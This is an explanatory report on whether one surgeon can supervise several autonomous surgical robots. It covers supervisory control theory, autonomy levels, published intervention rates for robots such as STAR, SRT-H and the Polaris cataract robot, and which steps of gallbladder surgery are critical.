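# One surgeon supervising several surgical robots: handoff, critical steps and workload

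## What it means for one surgeon to supervise several robots

Surgical robots hold and move instruments in or on a patient's body. In most operations that use one, a surgeon steers every movement, so each operation occupies a surgeon from start to finish. A few surgeons have proposed that robots carry out the routine parts of operations by themselves, on several patients at a time, while one surgeon watches all of them and takes over when a patient needs it. No hospital seems to work this way yet.

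The clearest advocates of having one surgeon supervise several robots are in cataract surgery, which replaces a clouded lens in the eye with an artificial one. The surgeon makes a small cut in the cornea, opens the thin capsule that holds the lens, breaks the lens up with ultrasound, sucks out the pieces and slides the new lens into the empty capsule. American surgeons do this more than four million times a year, according to CataractCoach's *World's First Robotic Cataract Surgery* (2025). The steps follow much the same order every time, and eyes differ less than abdomens do, so it is an obvious operation to try to automate.

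### The proposal

In late 2024, Uday Devgan, a cataract surgeon in Los Angeles, wrote in CataractCoach's *Robot-Assisted Cataract Surgery* that "one surgeon can supervise multiple robots at once" and can pause any of them and take over. He argued that the need for cataract operations is growing faster than surgeons' capacity to perform them, and that robots would let each surgeon do more cases per hour. Devgan disclosed in the same post that he advises Horizon Surgical Systems, which is building the robot he described, Polaris. Healio, a trade publication, soon repeated the proposal in *Safer procedures, less surgeon stress possible with robot-assisted cataract surgery* (2024).

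Some months before Devgan, David Chang, who heads the medical advisory board of another developer, ForSight Robotics, had imagined one surgeon monitoring several autonomous robots, as reported in Healio's *Robotic future may offer precision, efficiency for cataract surgery* (2024). The robots would operate on the routine eyes and ophthalmologists on the complex ones. A working system would probably need both Chang's safeguard of sorting patients beforehand and Devgan's of pausing the robot during surgery, since a routine operation can become difficult partway through. In the same article, the surgeon John Hovanesian thought a machine could probably do well on a soft cataract in an uncomplicated eye. He found it hard to imagine a first generation of such systems coping with a small pupil or with pseudoexfoliation, a condition in which flaky deposits build up in the eye and the fibres that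 hold the lens often weaken.

Devgan and Chang both have ties to companies that would sell the machines, and neither offered data on a surgeon supervising more than one, so their statements are best read as ambitions.

By 2026 Devgan's emphasis had changed. Krader, in *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, quotes him as saying that the robot's promise is equal outcomes, with every surgeon operating as well as the best ones do, rather than solving workforce shortages by replacing surgeons. A surgeon would still supervise each procedure, from a station a few feet or thousands of miles away. He called a robot that needs only supervision the "holy grail", a goal that Polaris had only partly reached in its first ten human operations. He did not say how many patients one surgeon would supervise.

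The two aims, equal outcomes and more operations per surgeon, are compatible but place different requirements on the robot. Equal outcomes are possible even if a surgeon watches each robot from the first cut to the last. But a surgeon who has to watch throughout can do few, if any, more operations, because the only time saved comes from the robot working faster than a human hand. A larger increase requires robots that the surgeon can safely look away from.

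### The work of a supervisor

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automated system, watches it work and intervenes when needed. The term is older than surgical robots. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, took it from the analogy with a boss and a staff. The boss gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy were thinking of aircraft, power stations, undersea vehicles and factory robots. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five functions. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) calls them plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn, and applies them to programmers who oversee AI coding agents.

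For a cataract surgeon, planning starts in the clinic, where the surgeon examines the eye, decides whether it suits the robot, chooses the replacement lens and works out how the operation should go. Teaching turns that plan into instructions the machine can follow. *The Robotic Revolution in Cataract Surgery* (Krader, 2023) reports one way to do this, which Jean-Pierre Hubschman, a co-founder of Horizon, described to a congress of eye surgeons. In his description, Polaris builds a model of the eye's anatomy from live images and proposes a path for the instrument. The surgeon checks and approves the path, and the robot then follows it.

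Monitoring means watching whether the operation is going as planned and making small corrections, such as to the fluid pressure in the eye, while the robot continues. Intervening means stopping the automatic operation and either giving new instructions or taking the instruments. Learning means using what happened to plan better afterwards. For example, the surgeon might find that this robot does poorly with very dense lenses and that such patients should go to a human from the start.

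These functions run at different speeds. Sheridan and Hennessy drew three loops: a very fast one inside monitoring, a slower one from intervening back to instructing, and a slow one from learning back to planning. In an operating room, these might take seconds, minutes and weeks. In *Automation*, a short later text, Sheridan added a sixth function, diagnosing the problem, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis matters a good deal here because a surgeon who turns to an eye from another patient has to work out what has gone wrong while the problem develops, whereas one who has watched the eye from the beginning may know at once.

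### Teleoperation, supervised autonomy and the six levels

In supervisory control in the strict sense, the computer closes the control loop. It senses the tissue, moves the instrument, senses the result and corrects itself without waiting for the person. With most surgical robots, the surgeon closes that loop. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) gives the da Vinci system, used for keyhole operations, as an example of teleoperation, in which the surgeon directs every movement from a console. In supervised autonomy, the robot performs a step by itself while a surgeon watches and can stop it. The paper's example is CyberKnife, a radiotherapy robot that aims beams at a tumour according to a plan the clinician has adjusted beforehand. Shared control lies between the two. With the Steady Hand robot for retinal surgery, for example, the surgeon and the robot hold the same instrument,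 and the robot damps the surgeon's tremor.

A teleoperating surgeon uses both hands and both eyes on one patient, so a second robot would stand idle however good the console. Any plan for one surgeon to run several robots therefore depends on supervised autonomy, at least for most of each operation. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) treats "supervisory-controlled" robots as a separate category, in which the surgeon plans and oversees the operation but does not directly take part in carrying it out.

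The usual scale for how much a robot does alone comes from an editorial, *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017). It has six levels of autonomy, modelled on those that carmakers use for automated driving. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, used an adapted version to sort the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. They screened 37,981 database records up to December 2023 and found 49 distinct surgical robots.

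| Level | Who does what | Surgical example | Cleared robots in Lee and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot reproduces the surgeon's movements | da Vinci under console control | Not counted |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control; the robot guides or limits the movement | Mako, which holds the surgeon's bone cutter inside a planned boundary | 42 |
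| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon starts a specific task and the robot performs it | A running suture along a line the surgeon has indicated | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates a strategy; the surgeon selects or approves it | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | None cleared; Yang and colleagues imagined a "robotic resident" | 0 |
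| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | None | 0 |

The three robots at Level 3 mill bone, guide prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. None of them dissects or sews soft tissue inside the body. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at Level 3.

The count is three years old and leaves out anything the FDA has cleared since 2023. No later count seems to have replaced it, and two reviews from the second half of 2026, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* and *The robotic PIANO*, still rely on it.

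The level numbers call for some caution because authors disagree about where a given machine belongs. Yang and colleagues put teleoperation at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues put it at Level 1, which is one reason the Level 1 row is so full. Lee and colleagues put bone milling at Level 3, but Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put it at Level 4. The levels are also a poor guide to how closely someone has to watch a robot, which is what matters most when one surgeon supervises several. Yang and colleagues wrote that a Level 3 surgical robot can perform a task without close oversight, yet the surgeon who uses TSolution One watches the monitor and the cutting tool while the robot works. The levels don't measure danger either, since risk depends on the procedure, as Lee and colleagues point out.

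### Machines that already carry out an approved plan

Bone milling is the older of two well-established cases. Yip and Das describe how the ROBODOC robot prepares bone for a knee implant. A surgeon first fixes small titanium pins in the patient's leg, and a CT scan records their positions. Software uses the scan to generate a cutting plan, the surgeon verifies it, and the robot mills the cavity while the surgeon supervises. In clinical trials, the surfaces the robot milled were smoother and closer to the plan than those surgeons cut by hand. The method works because bone is stiff, so once the pins line up with the scan, the plan still fits the patient an hour later. That can't be guaranteed for a bowel or a lens capsule.

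In LASIK, the laser operation that corrects eyesight, the surgeon selects the patient, sets the treatment and docks the eye to a first laser, which cuts a thin flap in the cornea. The surgeon lifts the flap by hand. A second laser reshapes the cornea underneath while tracking the eye's movements hundreds of times per second. The surgeon then puts the flap back. Some cataract surgeons use a similar laser early in the operation. After the surgeon confirms the plan, the laser makes the corneal cuts, opens the capsule and divides the lens, and the surgeon can interrupt it at any point. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes dental robots that drill the jaw and place an implant according to a plan, under a clinician's continuous supervision.

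So patients and regulators have already accepted that a machine may cut tissue once a surgeon has approved how. But in all these procedures the surgeon stays with one patient, and the machine does a narrow job that is largely planned in advance. Much of this would count as automatic rather than autonomous under the definitions that Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues give in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*. An automatic system behaves predictably and makes small adjustments but fails when conditions change too much, whereas an autonomous one can draw up a new plan. An automatic machine is easier to supervise because the surgeon knows what it will do next, but the surgeon has to intervene whenever the tissue departs from the plan. More autonomy could mean fewer interventions, but it would also make the machine's behaviour harder to predict.

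### Why several robots are a different problem

Devgan compares the cataract robot to an airliner's autopilot and, in later remarks, to a self-driving Tesla supervised by a human. Both comparisons make the proposal look better than it is, because an airliner has two pilots for one autopilot and each Tesla has its own driver. They are little help in understanding how one surgeon would supervise four robots.

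The theory of supervisory control allowed from the start for one person to supervise several systems. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that one supervisor with one computer may serve many lower-level control systems, and they regarded this arrangement as a proven way to organise complex systems. They also warned that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in such a system at once, so the system has to raise an alert when something may need attention, supply only the information needed for the decision, and suggest what to do or lay out the likely results. They added that keeping the parts of a system separate is efficient while all goes well, but makes it very hard to tell what state the system is in once something goes wrong.

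A surgeon supervising one robot can watch the operation closely and may notice that the capsule is wrinkling oddly before any software registers a fault. With four robots, the surgeon can watch only one operation closely at a time, so the other three patients' safety depends on the robot and on whatever raises the alert. A missed alert in one of those three operations can lead to the loss of the patient's eye, whereas it would do little harm if the surgeon were already watching.

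Two patients may also need the surgeon at the same time. If each robot needs help for a tenth of its working time, at random moments, two robots will both need it at once about 1 percent of the time. With four robots, at least two will need it at once about 5 percent of the time. The real figures could be better or much worse, and the workload formulas for such systems are more detailed than this calculation. But the problem does not exist with one robot, and it grows faster than the number of robots.

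Devgan's pause button helps only if a pause is harmless. A surgeon can pause a bone-milling robot without harm, but pausing a cataract operation leaves the eye with an open wound, possibly with an instrument inside and fluid running through it to keep its shape, and the patient is usually awake. A surgeon supervising one robot can take over almost as soon as it stops, but a surgeon supervising several may have to finish with another patient first.

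Trust also affects how many robots one surgeon can supervise. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators who distrust an automated system spend extra time checking its details and at some point would rather do the job themselves. Such a surgeon could not supervise many robots. Too much trust is no safer. They cite an experiment in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer despite clear evidence that they did it better and faster themselves. Supervisors act on their impression of how trustworthy the machine is, and that impression can be wrong.

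*The robotic PIANO* recommends that for each automated function someone state where it may operate, how it can fail, how control passes to a human, who may override it and which person is accountable. For one surgeon and several robots, the design has to answer at least these questions:

- Which steps can the robot finish without a surgeon watching closely, and in which patients?
- Which steps need the surgeon every time, and can the schedule keep two of them from falling together?
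- What will reveal that a routine step has turned dangerous, and how early?
- How long can the robot safely hold still, and is that longer than the surgeon needs to understand the problem and take control?
- After hours of uneventful watching, will the surgeon still be quick and practised enough to help?
- Who goes to the second patient when two need a surgeon at once?
- Who answers for an injury that happened while the surgeon was attending to someone else, and what should the patient know about the arrangement before agreeing to it?

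## How far surgical robots can work without a surgeon's hands

A surgeon can look away from a robot only while it needs no help. The most useful figure is therefore the intervention rate, which is how often a human has to act per operation or per hour of robot work. Few rates have been published, and they come from very different test conditions. Some teams test on phantoms, which are artificial organs. Others work ex vivo, on organs taken from dead animals, or in vivo, in a living body, where tissue bleeds, swells and moves with every breath. One robot needed twice as many corrections per stitch in living pigs as on phantoms.

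### Stitching intestine

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two cut ends of intestine together. The join must be watertight, because leaking bowel contents can cause a fatal infection. It requires about twenty evenly spaced stitches in a soft tube that keeps moving.

STAR first operated on living pigs in open surgery, with the intestine outside the body. A statement from Children's National, the hospital where the team worked, presents this as the first such operation on a live subject (*Supervised autonomous in vivo robotic surgery on soft tissues is feasible*). *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016) reports better results than expert surgeons achieved. But an operator had to monitor each small step. The team's next paper, *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022), reports that the robot had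 completed only 57.8 percent of the stitches without an adjustment in the earlier work.

The 2022 version worked through small openings in the abdomen. Before the robot started, a surgeon made the openings, cut through a loop of small bowel and hung the two ends in position with temporary stitches. The team then put fluorescent markers on the corners of the tissue, which the robot's camera could pick out even through blood. From there the work went in a cycle:

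1. The software waits for the pause at the end of a breath, when the tissue lies still, and builds a three-dimensional image of it.
2. It generates two stitch plans, one with even spacing and one with extra stitches at the corners to prevent leaks. It also checks whether the tool would collide with the tissue.
3. The operator chooses and approves a plan.
4. The robot places a stitch, waits while an assistant clears the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
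5. The camera takes another image. If any marker has moved more than 3 mm, the software asks the operator for a new plan. Otherwise it suggests carrying on with the old one.

The threshold is 3 mm because a shift that large is more than half the width of the tool's jaw, so a stitch placed by the old plan could miss. The timing is also tight, because the tissue stays still for about 1.1 seconds at the end of each breath and the needle takes half a second to go through.

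STAR could not detect when it had missed a stitch. The operator had to notice, shift the tool a few millimetres through an on-screen control and have the robot repeat the stitch. On phantoms this happened 20 times in 118 stitches, so the robot got 83 percent right at the first attempt. In four living pigs, 29 of 86 stitches needed a manual adjustment, so the share fell to 66 percent. The 83 percent in the paper's introduction is the phantom figure. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the extra corrections to differences in the pigs' sizes, escaping gas, swollen tissue that did not fit in the jaw, and a tool that bent under load. About half of the corrections were at the corners.

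This is respectable by a surgeon's standards. In a fifth pig, a surgeon doing the same job by hand with ordinary keyhole instruments had to reposition the needle 9 times in 21 stitches. But a surgeon who misses a stitch notices and tries again, whereas STAR relied on an operator to catch the miss. The team planned to add a sensor to check that both layers of tissue were in the jaw before the needle fired, so that the operator would no longer have to watch for missed stitches.

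The experiments on living pigs also involved more supervision by design. For safety, the operator fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch and approved each firing of the needle. With 86 stitches in just over four hours of robot work, the operator had to give an approval roughly every three minutes, in addition to making corrections, which leaves little time to look after another patient.

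The robot was also slow, taking an average of 62 minutes to do the stitching, compared with 25.6 for the surgeon in the fifth pig. Planning took 8.5 of those 62 minutes and supervision about 10, and the team had also set cautious speed limits. One control animal is weak evidence, but if a robot takes 2.4 times as long as a surgeon, the surgeon has to supervise at least three robots to get more stitching done than by hand. The whole procedure lasted about four hours, and people opened the abdomen, prepared the bowel and closed up afterwards. Full autonomy at the stitching step would have freed a surgeon for about a quarter of that time.

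A week later the team tested the joins under pressure. Two of STAR's four held at 1.2 psi, the highest pressure used, as did the surgeon's. The other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. Saeidi and colleagues considered the average consistent with their earlier open operations and concluded that STAR could match expert surgeons on leaks. That conclusion is generous, given that two of the four joins were weak and there was only one animal for comparison. The phantom tests gave firmer evidence that STAR's stitches were more evenly spaced than those of surgeons working by hand or with a da Vinci.

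### Clipping and cutting around the gallbladder

STAR follows rules that engineers wrote for one task. Axel Krieger, who worked on STAR, and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and Stanford later built the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), which learns from recordings of people operating. It runs on a research version of the da Vinci and needs no markers on the tissue. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the system on part of a gallbladder removal (cholecystectomy).

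To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon first clears away tissue to expose two small tubes, the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies the gallbladder. The surgeon closes each tube with clips, cuts it, and then peels the gallbladder off the liver. SRT-H does the clipping and cutting. The team divided this work into 17 tasks: grasp the neck of the gallbladder, put three clips on the left tube and cut it, then do the same on the right, returning the instrument to its starting position after every clip and cut.

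The system uses two policies, which are learned programs that turn camera images and the state of the robot into an output, usually a movement. The high-level policy produces words instead. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a detailed summary of the research, explains that every three seconds this policy takes in the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body. It then produces a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube", a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right", and a flag that shows whether a correction is needed. If the flag is on, the system passes the corrective instruction to the low-level policy; if it is off, the system passes the task instruction. The low-level policy combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and from two cameras on the instruments, and generates about the next two seconds of movement for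 the arms.

The high-level policy chose the right task instruction 97 percent of the time and set the flag correctly 95 percent of the time, but it chose the right correction from 18 options only 70 percent of the time. Wrong corrections are less serious than this rate suggests because a new instruction follows three seconds later and the robot can try again, except after a cut, which can't be undone.

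*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the policies' training data, which consists of about 18,000 demonstrations, some 20 hours in all, on 34 pig gallbladders. In roughly 13,000 of them, the task went normally. In the other 5,000 or so, the operator began with an instrument in the wrong place and showed how to get back on course, to teach the policies how to recover. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident gave the demonstrations. They repeated each task many times on the same organ, using clips that did not lock and scissors that they did not fully close until the last repetition.

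The trained system then completed all 17 tasks on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, without human intervention. It corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, according to ZME Science. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), describes one case in which the gripper missed the gallbladder and another in which the clip applier reached for both tubes at once, until a corrective instruction steered it back to one. With STAR, the operator would have had to correct each of these errors.

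Recovery matters because errors accumulate over a long procedure. If each of 17 tasks succeeded 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only 84 percent of the time. In an ablation study, the team separately tested SRT-H without corrective instructions, without the instrument cameras, without an extra round of training for the high-level policy, and with a single policy in place of two. They compared success, duration and the ability to recover, and report that the two-level design made the robot better at getting out of bad positions.

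Eight successes in eight attempts is striking, but too few to establish a failure rate, and the setting was easy in several ways. The organs came from dead animals, so nothing bled or breathed, although the robot also succeeded when the team added red dye to imitate blood. The 17 tasks start after somebody has exposed the two tubes, which is delicate work. When Hansen and colleagues collected the training data, people did this dissection, a third robot arm held the gallbladder upright, and the camera stayed still. They also left out about 10 percent of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched, though patients with such anatomy would need a surgeon most.

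SRT-H also needed some routine help that was not counted as intervention. It paused whenever a person had to load a clip or change a tool, which happens seven times per gallbladder according to the task list. A nurse could do this instead of the surgeon, but each robot would still need a person at the table. In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H was about 41 percent slower than an expert surgeon, though it moved its instruments less, and more smoothly.

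Press coverage overstated the result. New Atlas wrongly described it as a complete gallbladder removal. The Robot Report quoted Krieger comparing STAR to a car driven along a carefully mapped route and SRT-H to one that can navigate "any road, in any condition". His description of STAR is fair, but his claim about SRT-H goes well beyond what a bench test on eight organs showed.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) gives some idea of how SRT-H might fail. It reports tests of the policy on three of the tasks, both on nine other pig tissues and in a simulator trained to generate realistic video of the robot. In the simulator, failures included missing the duct with the scissors and grabbing and cutting the wrong tube. These failures may be partly due to the simulator, but a supervisor would have only the second or two before the blades close to catch an error like cutting the wrong tube.

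Krieger told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could always stop it and finish by hand. Nobody had to do so in the eight trials, so they provide no evidence on how well that would work. A surgeon can also correct SRT-H by speaking to it, without taking over. This might help a surgeon with several patients because a short command leaves both hands free, but the surgeon would still need to know what is happening in the patient being operated on.

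### Learned policies in living animals

The Johns Hopkins researchers seem to have begun testing on live animals, the obvious next step. In November 2026 Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist there, showed a conference in Las Vegas an example in which, he said, a robot performed part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig. The account in Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) is not a result that others can check, and the researchers do not seem to have published the experiment. It is not known how often anyone had to step in.

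Unberath argued more broadly that the evidence needed to show a robot is safe depends on how it decides what to do. If it carries out a fixed plan, as bone-milling robots do, a good part of the safety case is showing that it follows the plan accurately every time. If it chooses its next move from what it sees, testers also have to cover the range of anatomy, situations and operating rooms in which it will be choosing. One successful operation on a pig shows that this kind of autonomy is possible but gives little evidence about when it would fail.

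*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports that a learned policy completed a different operation, an appendectomy, in three of four live rabbits. The fourth attempt ended at the handover to the policy. In a better-known operation in July 2026, a humanoid robot removed a pig's gallbladder, but surgeons controlled it remotely, so it was not operating on its own (Shi, 2026, *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*).

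### Cataract surgery in people

Devgan carried out the first ten human operations with Polaris, the cataract robot, in October 2025. He controlled the robot throughout five of them, and in the other five he controlled some of the work and supervised the rest. Krader quotes him as saying there were no complications and the patients' vision afterwards was excellent.

These are the only operations on people among the systems described here, but they are the hardest to learn from because neither Devgan nor the manufacturer seems to have published which steps the robot did under supervision, how long they lasted or how often he took over. "A combination of surgeon control and surgeon supervision" could describe a modest achievement, such as supervising the robot while it makes a corneal cut, or a large one, such as supervising it while it breaks up the lens close to a capsule a few thousandths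 of a millimetre thick.

The robot Devgan used in October had two arms, one to hold the eye steady and one to work inside it. By June 2026 it had a second arm for working inside the eye and took up less floor space. Its software had also become better at identifying tissue from the camera and from optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the eye's layers in cross-section. Even a full account of the first ten operations would therefore describe an older version of the robot. A useful trial of the current version would record every step the robot began by itself and every time the surgeon stopped it.

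### Moving the camera through a whole operation

The systems described so far performed one or a few stages of an operation. A robot can work through a whole operation if its job is simple enough. In keyhole surgery, an assistant usually holds the camera and has to guess what the surgeon wants to see. Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon and found that about 70 percent dealt with guiding the camera. All 32 used simulations, phantoms or ex vivo tissue.

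Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in living pigs in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*. Surgeons removed a kidney by hand while a robot arm moved the camera. The software identified the stage of the operation, what each instrument was doing and to which tissue, then used rules based on where experienced surgeons look to decide whether to move the camera. It kept the cutting instrument near the centre of the picture during cutting, but when the surgeon was pushing bowel aside, it held a wider view and did not follow instruments that strayed to the edge.

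A surgeon with 27 years' experience finished the operation in 16.2 minutes, and the camera ran without intervention for 90.8 percent of that time. People stepped in only to wipe the lens. A surgeon with five years' experience took 35.4 minutes. The camera ran without intervention for 76.6 percent of that time, and people had to take it over four times.

The problems in the second operation are more informative than the percentages. Fluid leaked and the bowel swelled, which Gao and colleagues attribute partly to the surgeon's handling. The software misclassified the swollen bowel as connective tissue, so when the surgeon steadied it with the cutting instrument, the software classified the action as cutting and moved the camera closer. The camera touched the bowel, which smeared the lens, though the team saw no resulting injury. The robot needed help because the patient's condition had become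 unusual, which already demands more of the surgeon. Interventions clustered at such times are harder on a supervisor than the same number spread evenly over the day.

Gao and colleagues also compared the robot with a human camera assistant, who worked on the other kidney of the second pig. In that pig, the operation took 35.4 minutes with the robot and 21.0 with the human assistant. They report 25.8 minutes for the robot, but that is the average of the two robot-assisted operations, one of which the expert performed. The robot gave a steadier picture, and the surgeon reported less mental and physical effort with it.

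The surgeon was operating the entire time, so the 90.8 percent figure does not measure how much of an operation a surgeon could spend attending to another patient. The surgeon was also looking at the robot's picture and needed it for the next cut, which made a bad camera movement obvious at once, an advantage that a supervisor with several patients would not have.

### How often people stepped in

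None of these experiments had one surgeon supervise several robots. They tended to involve more people than robots. STAR needed an operator and an assistant for one robot, and SRT-H needed someone to load its clips.

The rates are hard to compare because each team used its own definition of an intervention. Saeidi and colleagues counted corrected stitches but not approvals. Kim and colleagues did not count clip loading. Gao and colleagues measured time as well as events, which gives a better idea of how busy a supervisor would be. In a separate test on a phantom, their camera robot needed less than one intervention per run on average, but a run lasted only about two minutes, so a low count per run can still mean frequent interventions. The hourly rates below are the teams' counts divided by their reported operating times.

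| Robot and job | Tissue | What people had to do | Interventions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR (2016), stitching in open surgery | Pig intestine | Adjust about 42% of stitches | Not calculated |
| STAR (2022), keyhole stitching | Phantom intestine | 20 corrections in 118 stitches | About 4 |
| STAR (2022), keyhole stitching | Four live pigs | 29 corrections in 86 stitches, plus approvals | About 7, without approvals |
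| SRT-H (2025), clipping and cutting | Eight ex vivo pig gallbladders | No corrections; load clips and change tools | 0, without clips and tools |
| Polaris (2025), cataract surgery | Ten patients, five with some supervision | Missing | Missing |
| Camera robot (2026), experienced surgeon | One live pig | Wipe the lens; 9.2% of the time | 0, without lens wiping |
| Camera robot (2026), less experienced surgeon | One live pig | Take over the camera four times; 23.4% of the time | About 7 |
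| Johns Hopkins gallbladder work (2026) | Live pig | Missing | Missing |

Four robots would need a correction about every two minutes, not counting any approvals, if they needed help as often as STAR did in live pigs, and none if they matched SRT-H's performance on the bench. A cataract robot in routine use would presumably fall somewhere between. Of the operations in the table, only the five partly supervised Polaris ones could have given an early indication of where.

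## Which steps are critical, and for which patients

An intervention rate counts a missed stitch, which a robot can redo, the same as an irreversible cut through the wrong duct. Before a surgeon looks away from a robot, someone has to work out which steps of the operation allow an irreversible error, and in which patients that error is likely.

### Phases, steps and gestures

Researchers who study videos of operations usually divide each operation at three scales. A phase lasts minutes and has a purpose, such as freeing the gallbladder from the liver. A step is part of a phase, such as clipping the artery. A gesture is a single movement, such as closing the jaws of the clip applier. *Cholec80-CVS* uses 80 videos of gallbladder operations in which every frame is labelled by phase. All 17 of SRT-H's tasks would fall within one phase, clipping and cutting.

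Marking individual steps as critical is usually a workable compromise between marking whole phases and marking every gesture. If a hospital marks the whole clipping phase, the surgeon also has to watch instrument changes and empty movements. Marking every gesture would put the surgeon in the position of STAR's operator, who approved each firing of the needle.

Whether a step is critical depends partly on how severe the likely harm is, whether anyone can undo it, how quickly it follows the error, and how much judgement the step needs. Severity alone would make nearly every step critical, since almost any step can kill a patient if it goes badly enough. The other three properties also affect what the surgeon has to do. If the harm is irreversible, the surgeon has to check before the robot acts, because an alarm afterwards would be too late. If the harm is quick but treatable, as with most bleeding,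 the surgeon has to be close enough to respond in time. If the step depends on judgement, the surgeon may only need to make the decision and can let the robot carry it out.

### Gallbladder removal and the wrong duct

Bile flows from the liver to the intestine through one main duct. The gallbladder connects to it through a short branch, the cystic duct. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to cut the cystic duct and the cystic artery and leave the main duct intact. Surgeons fear mistaking the main duct for the cystic duct, which is easy to do when scar tissue sticks the two together or when pulling on the gallbladder lines them up.

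| Step | A serious error | Can anyone undo it? | How fast harm follows | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp and lift the gallbladder | A tear that spills bile and stones | Usually, by washing out | Slowly | Little |
| Clear the tissue around the duct and artery | Bleeding, or a burn to the main duct | Bleeding usually; a burn may need repair | Bleeding at once; a leak over hours or days | A great deal |
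| Clip the duct and artery | A clip on the wrong tube | Often, before the cut | Slowly | Little, once the surgeon knows which tube is which |
| Cut between the clips | A cut through the main duct | Only by major repair | Injury at once, symptoms often days later | Little, once the surgeon knows which tube is which |
| Peel the gallbladder off the liver | Bleeding from the liver | Usually | Within minutes | Some |
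| Bag and remove it | Lost stones | Usually | Slowly | Little |

SRT-H could make the cut, which takes little skill, but only after people had exposed the tubes. Identifying which tube to cut is the hard part, and it is critical because it needs judgement. The cut is also critical because it makes a wrong identification permanent.

Repairing a bile duct that was cut by mistake often means joining the remaining duct to a loop of bowel, and some patients need repeated procedures. *Critical View of Safety Minimizes Risk of Bile Duct Injury* (Peregrin, 2025) cites long-term mortality as high as 20.8 percent among injured patients, which is higher than their age would predict.

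### The critical view of safety

The accepted safeguard is the critical view of safety, which Steven Strasberg and colleagues introduced in 1995. The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) lists its three criteria in *Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries*:

1. The surgeon has cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the main duct from the liver and the liver's lower edge.
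2. The lower third of the gallbladder is separate from the liver, so that the surface it was attached to is visible.
3. Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

If all three hold, the two structures should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The surgeon does not have to expose the main duct, which would bring its own risks. SAGES suggests looking from the front and from behind, and pausing to confirm the view before clipping or cutting any duct.

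The evidence that the critical view prevents injuries is indirect. Brunt, Deziel and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Cholecystectomy Multi-society Practice Guideline*, found no study that compared it directly with other methods, and recommended it on expert opinion. Their best support came from looking back at operations that went wrong. Operative reports documented the critical view in only 33 of 528 bile duct injuries treated in Amsterdam. In a set of videos, surgeons achieved it in none of the 11 operations with an injury, but in 72 percent of operations without complications. Difficult anatomy could explain part of this, since it makes the view harder to achieve and an injury more likely.

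Burns, Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy*, found no statistical link between the critical view and fewer injuries. This is weak evidence against the critical view, because the studies they reviewed had too few injuries to show a difference. If the usual injury rate is 3 in 1,000, a trial would need roughly 30,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a precaution that halved the rate.

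Peregrin and SAGES both give a bile duct injury rate of 3 in 1,000 for keyhole gallbladder surgery. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) counted only injuries that needed surgical reconstruction within a year, among older Americans who had the operation in hospital between 2010 and 2021. It found a rate of 2.3 in 1,000 after ordinary keyhole surgery and 7.2 in 1,000 when the surgeon used a robot.

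Surgeons teleoperated these robots, so the difference is not direct evidence about autonomy. Brendan Visser, a Stanford surgeon whom Peregrin interviewed, suspects that surgeons choose the robot for the most complex gallbladders. Mullens and colleagues tested that explanation by dividing patients into thirds by their risk of complications. The robot's injury rate was about three times higher in every group, and low-risk patients who had robotic surgery had more injuries than high-risk patients who had ordinary keyhole surgery. Surgeons still learning to use the robot may account for some of the gap. In any case, an autonomous robot has to be as safe as ordinary keyhole surgery, which would take many operations to test. Even 1,000 operations without an injury would only just show, with 95 percent confidence, that a robot's injury rate was below 3 in 1,000.

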